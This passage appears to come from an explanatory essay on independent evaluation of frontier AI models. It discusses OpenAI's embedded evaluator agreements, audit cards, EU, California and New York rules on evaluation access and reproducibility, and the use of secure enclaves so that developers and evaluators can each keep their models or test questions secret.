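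Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves individual members of the research teams, and that it can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

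OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. The critics are right that this is less access than an employee has, but how much that matters depends on the task. An evaluator who has both systems, the prompts, the settings and the grader could rerun a comparison without reading any Slack messages.

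Informal contact may be essential for finding out how the developer chose the prompts. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo in passing that colleagues dropped 30 prompts after seeing the results. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This offers some protection, but readers would learn only that some information was missing.

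Because the terms vary so much, a report on a rerun needs to describe them. Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards for this purpose in 2025. A card records who the evaluators are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. For a mitigation comparison, the entry on access would have to cover each system separately, because an evaluator may have had free use of the released model but only a few hours with the helpful-only one.

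### What the law requires

In Europe, the main text is the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The final version, from July 2025, asks signatories to make their model evaluations reproducible. It also asks them to use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find anyone suitable. The Code requires "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their three levels to clarify that word, though their interpretation, while careful, is their own.

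The second draft of the Code would have required results with and without mitigations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the final text requires signatories to give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest mitigations for monitoring after release. It also requires evaluators to assess how well the mitigations work, including against attackers. Together, these provisions could give an evaluator both halves of a comparison, but they don't require anyone to report the difference, and neither lets an ordinary researcher demand access.

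California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and the largest developers to publish a safety framework as well. Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They then have to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The retention requirement preserves some evidence for a later investigation, but it doesn't entitle outside researchers to see it.

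New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law, so researchers would need to check whether the amended text keeps this requirement. Even the original clause required only record-keeping, and a researcher would still have needed the developer's permission to use the models.

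### Letting both sides keep their secrets

Sometimes the evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret. SecureBio, for example, might want to run virology questions on a helpful-only model without showing them to the developer, while the developer doesn't want to hand over the model. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read, could let them work together. The developer loads the two systems being compared in encrypted form, and the evaluator loads the questions and the grader. A program that both sides have inspected then runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the results they agreed on, such as the number of unsafe answers from each system.

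The technology is still awkward to use. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one side prove a calculation is correct without revealing its data, probably need to become more efficient before they can handle very large models reliably.

An enclave can also leak information through its permitted results. If an evaluator can submit one prompt at a time and receive a count each time, the counts reveal how the model handled every prompt. The two sides therefore have to limit the number of runs or release only totals from large batches. But nobody can find grading errors from totals alone. If the enclave's count is 31 unsafe answers and the developer's was 12, someone has to read the flagged answers to learn whether the difference comes from the model or the grader. The agreement has to name someone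 both sides trust to do this.
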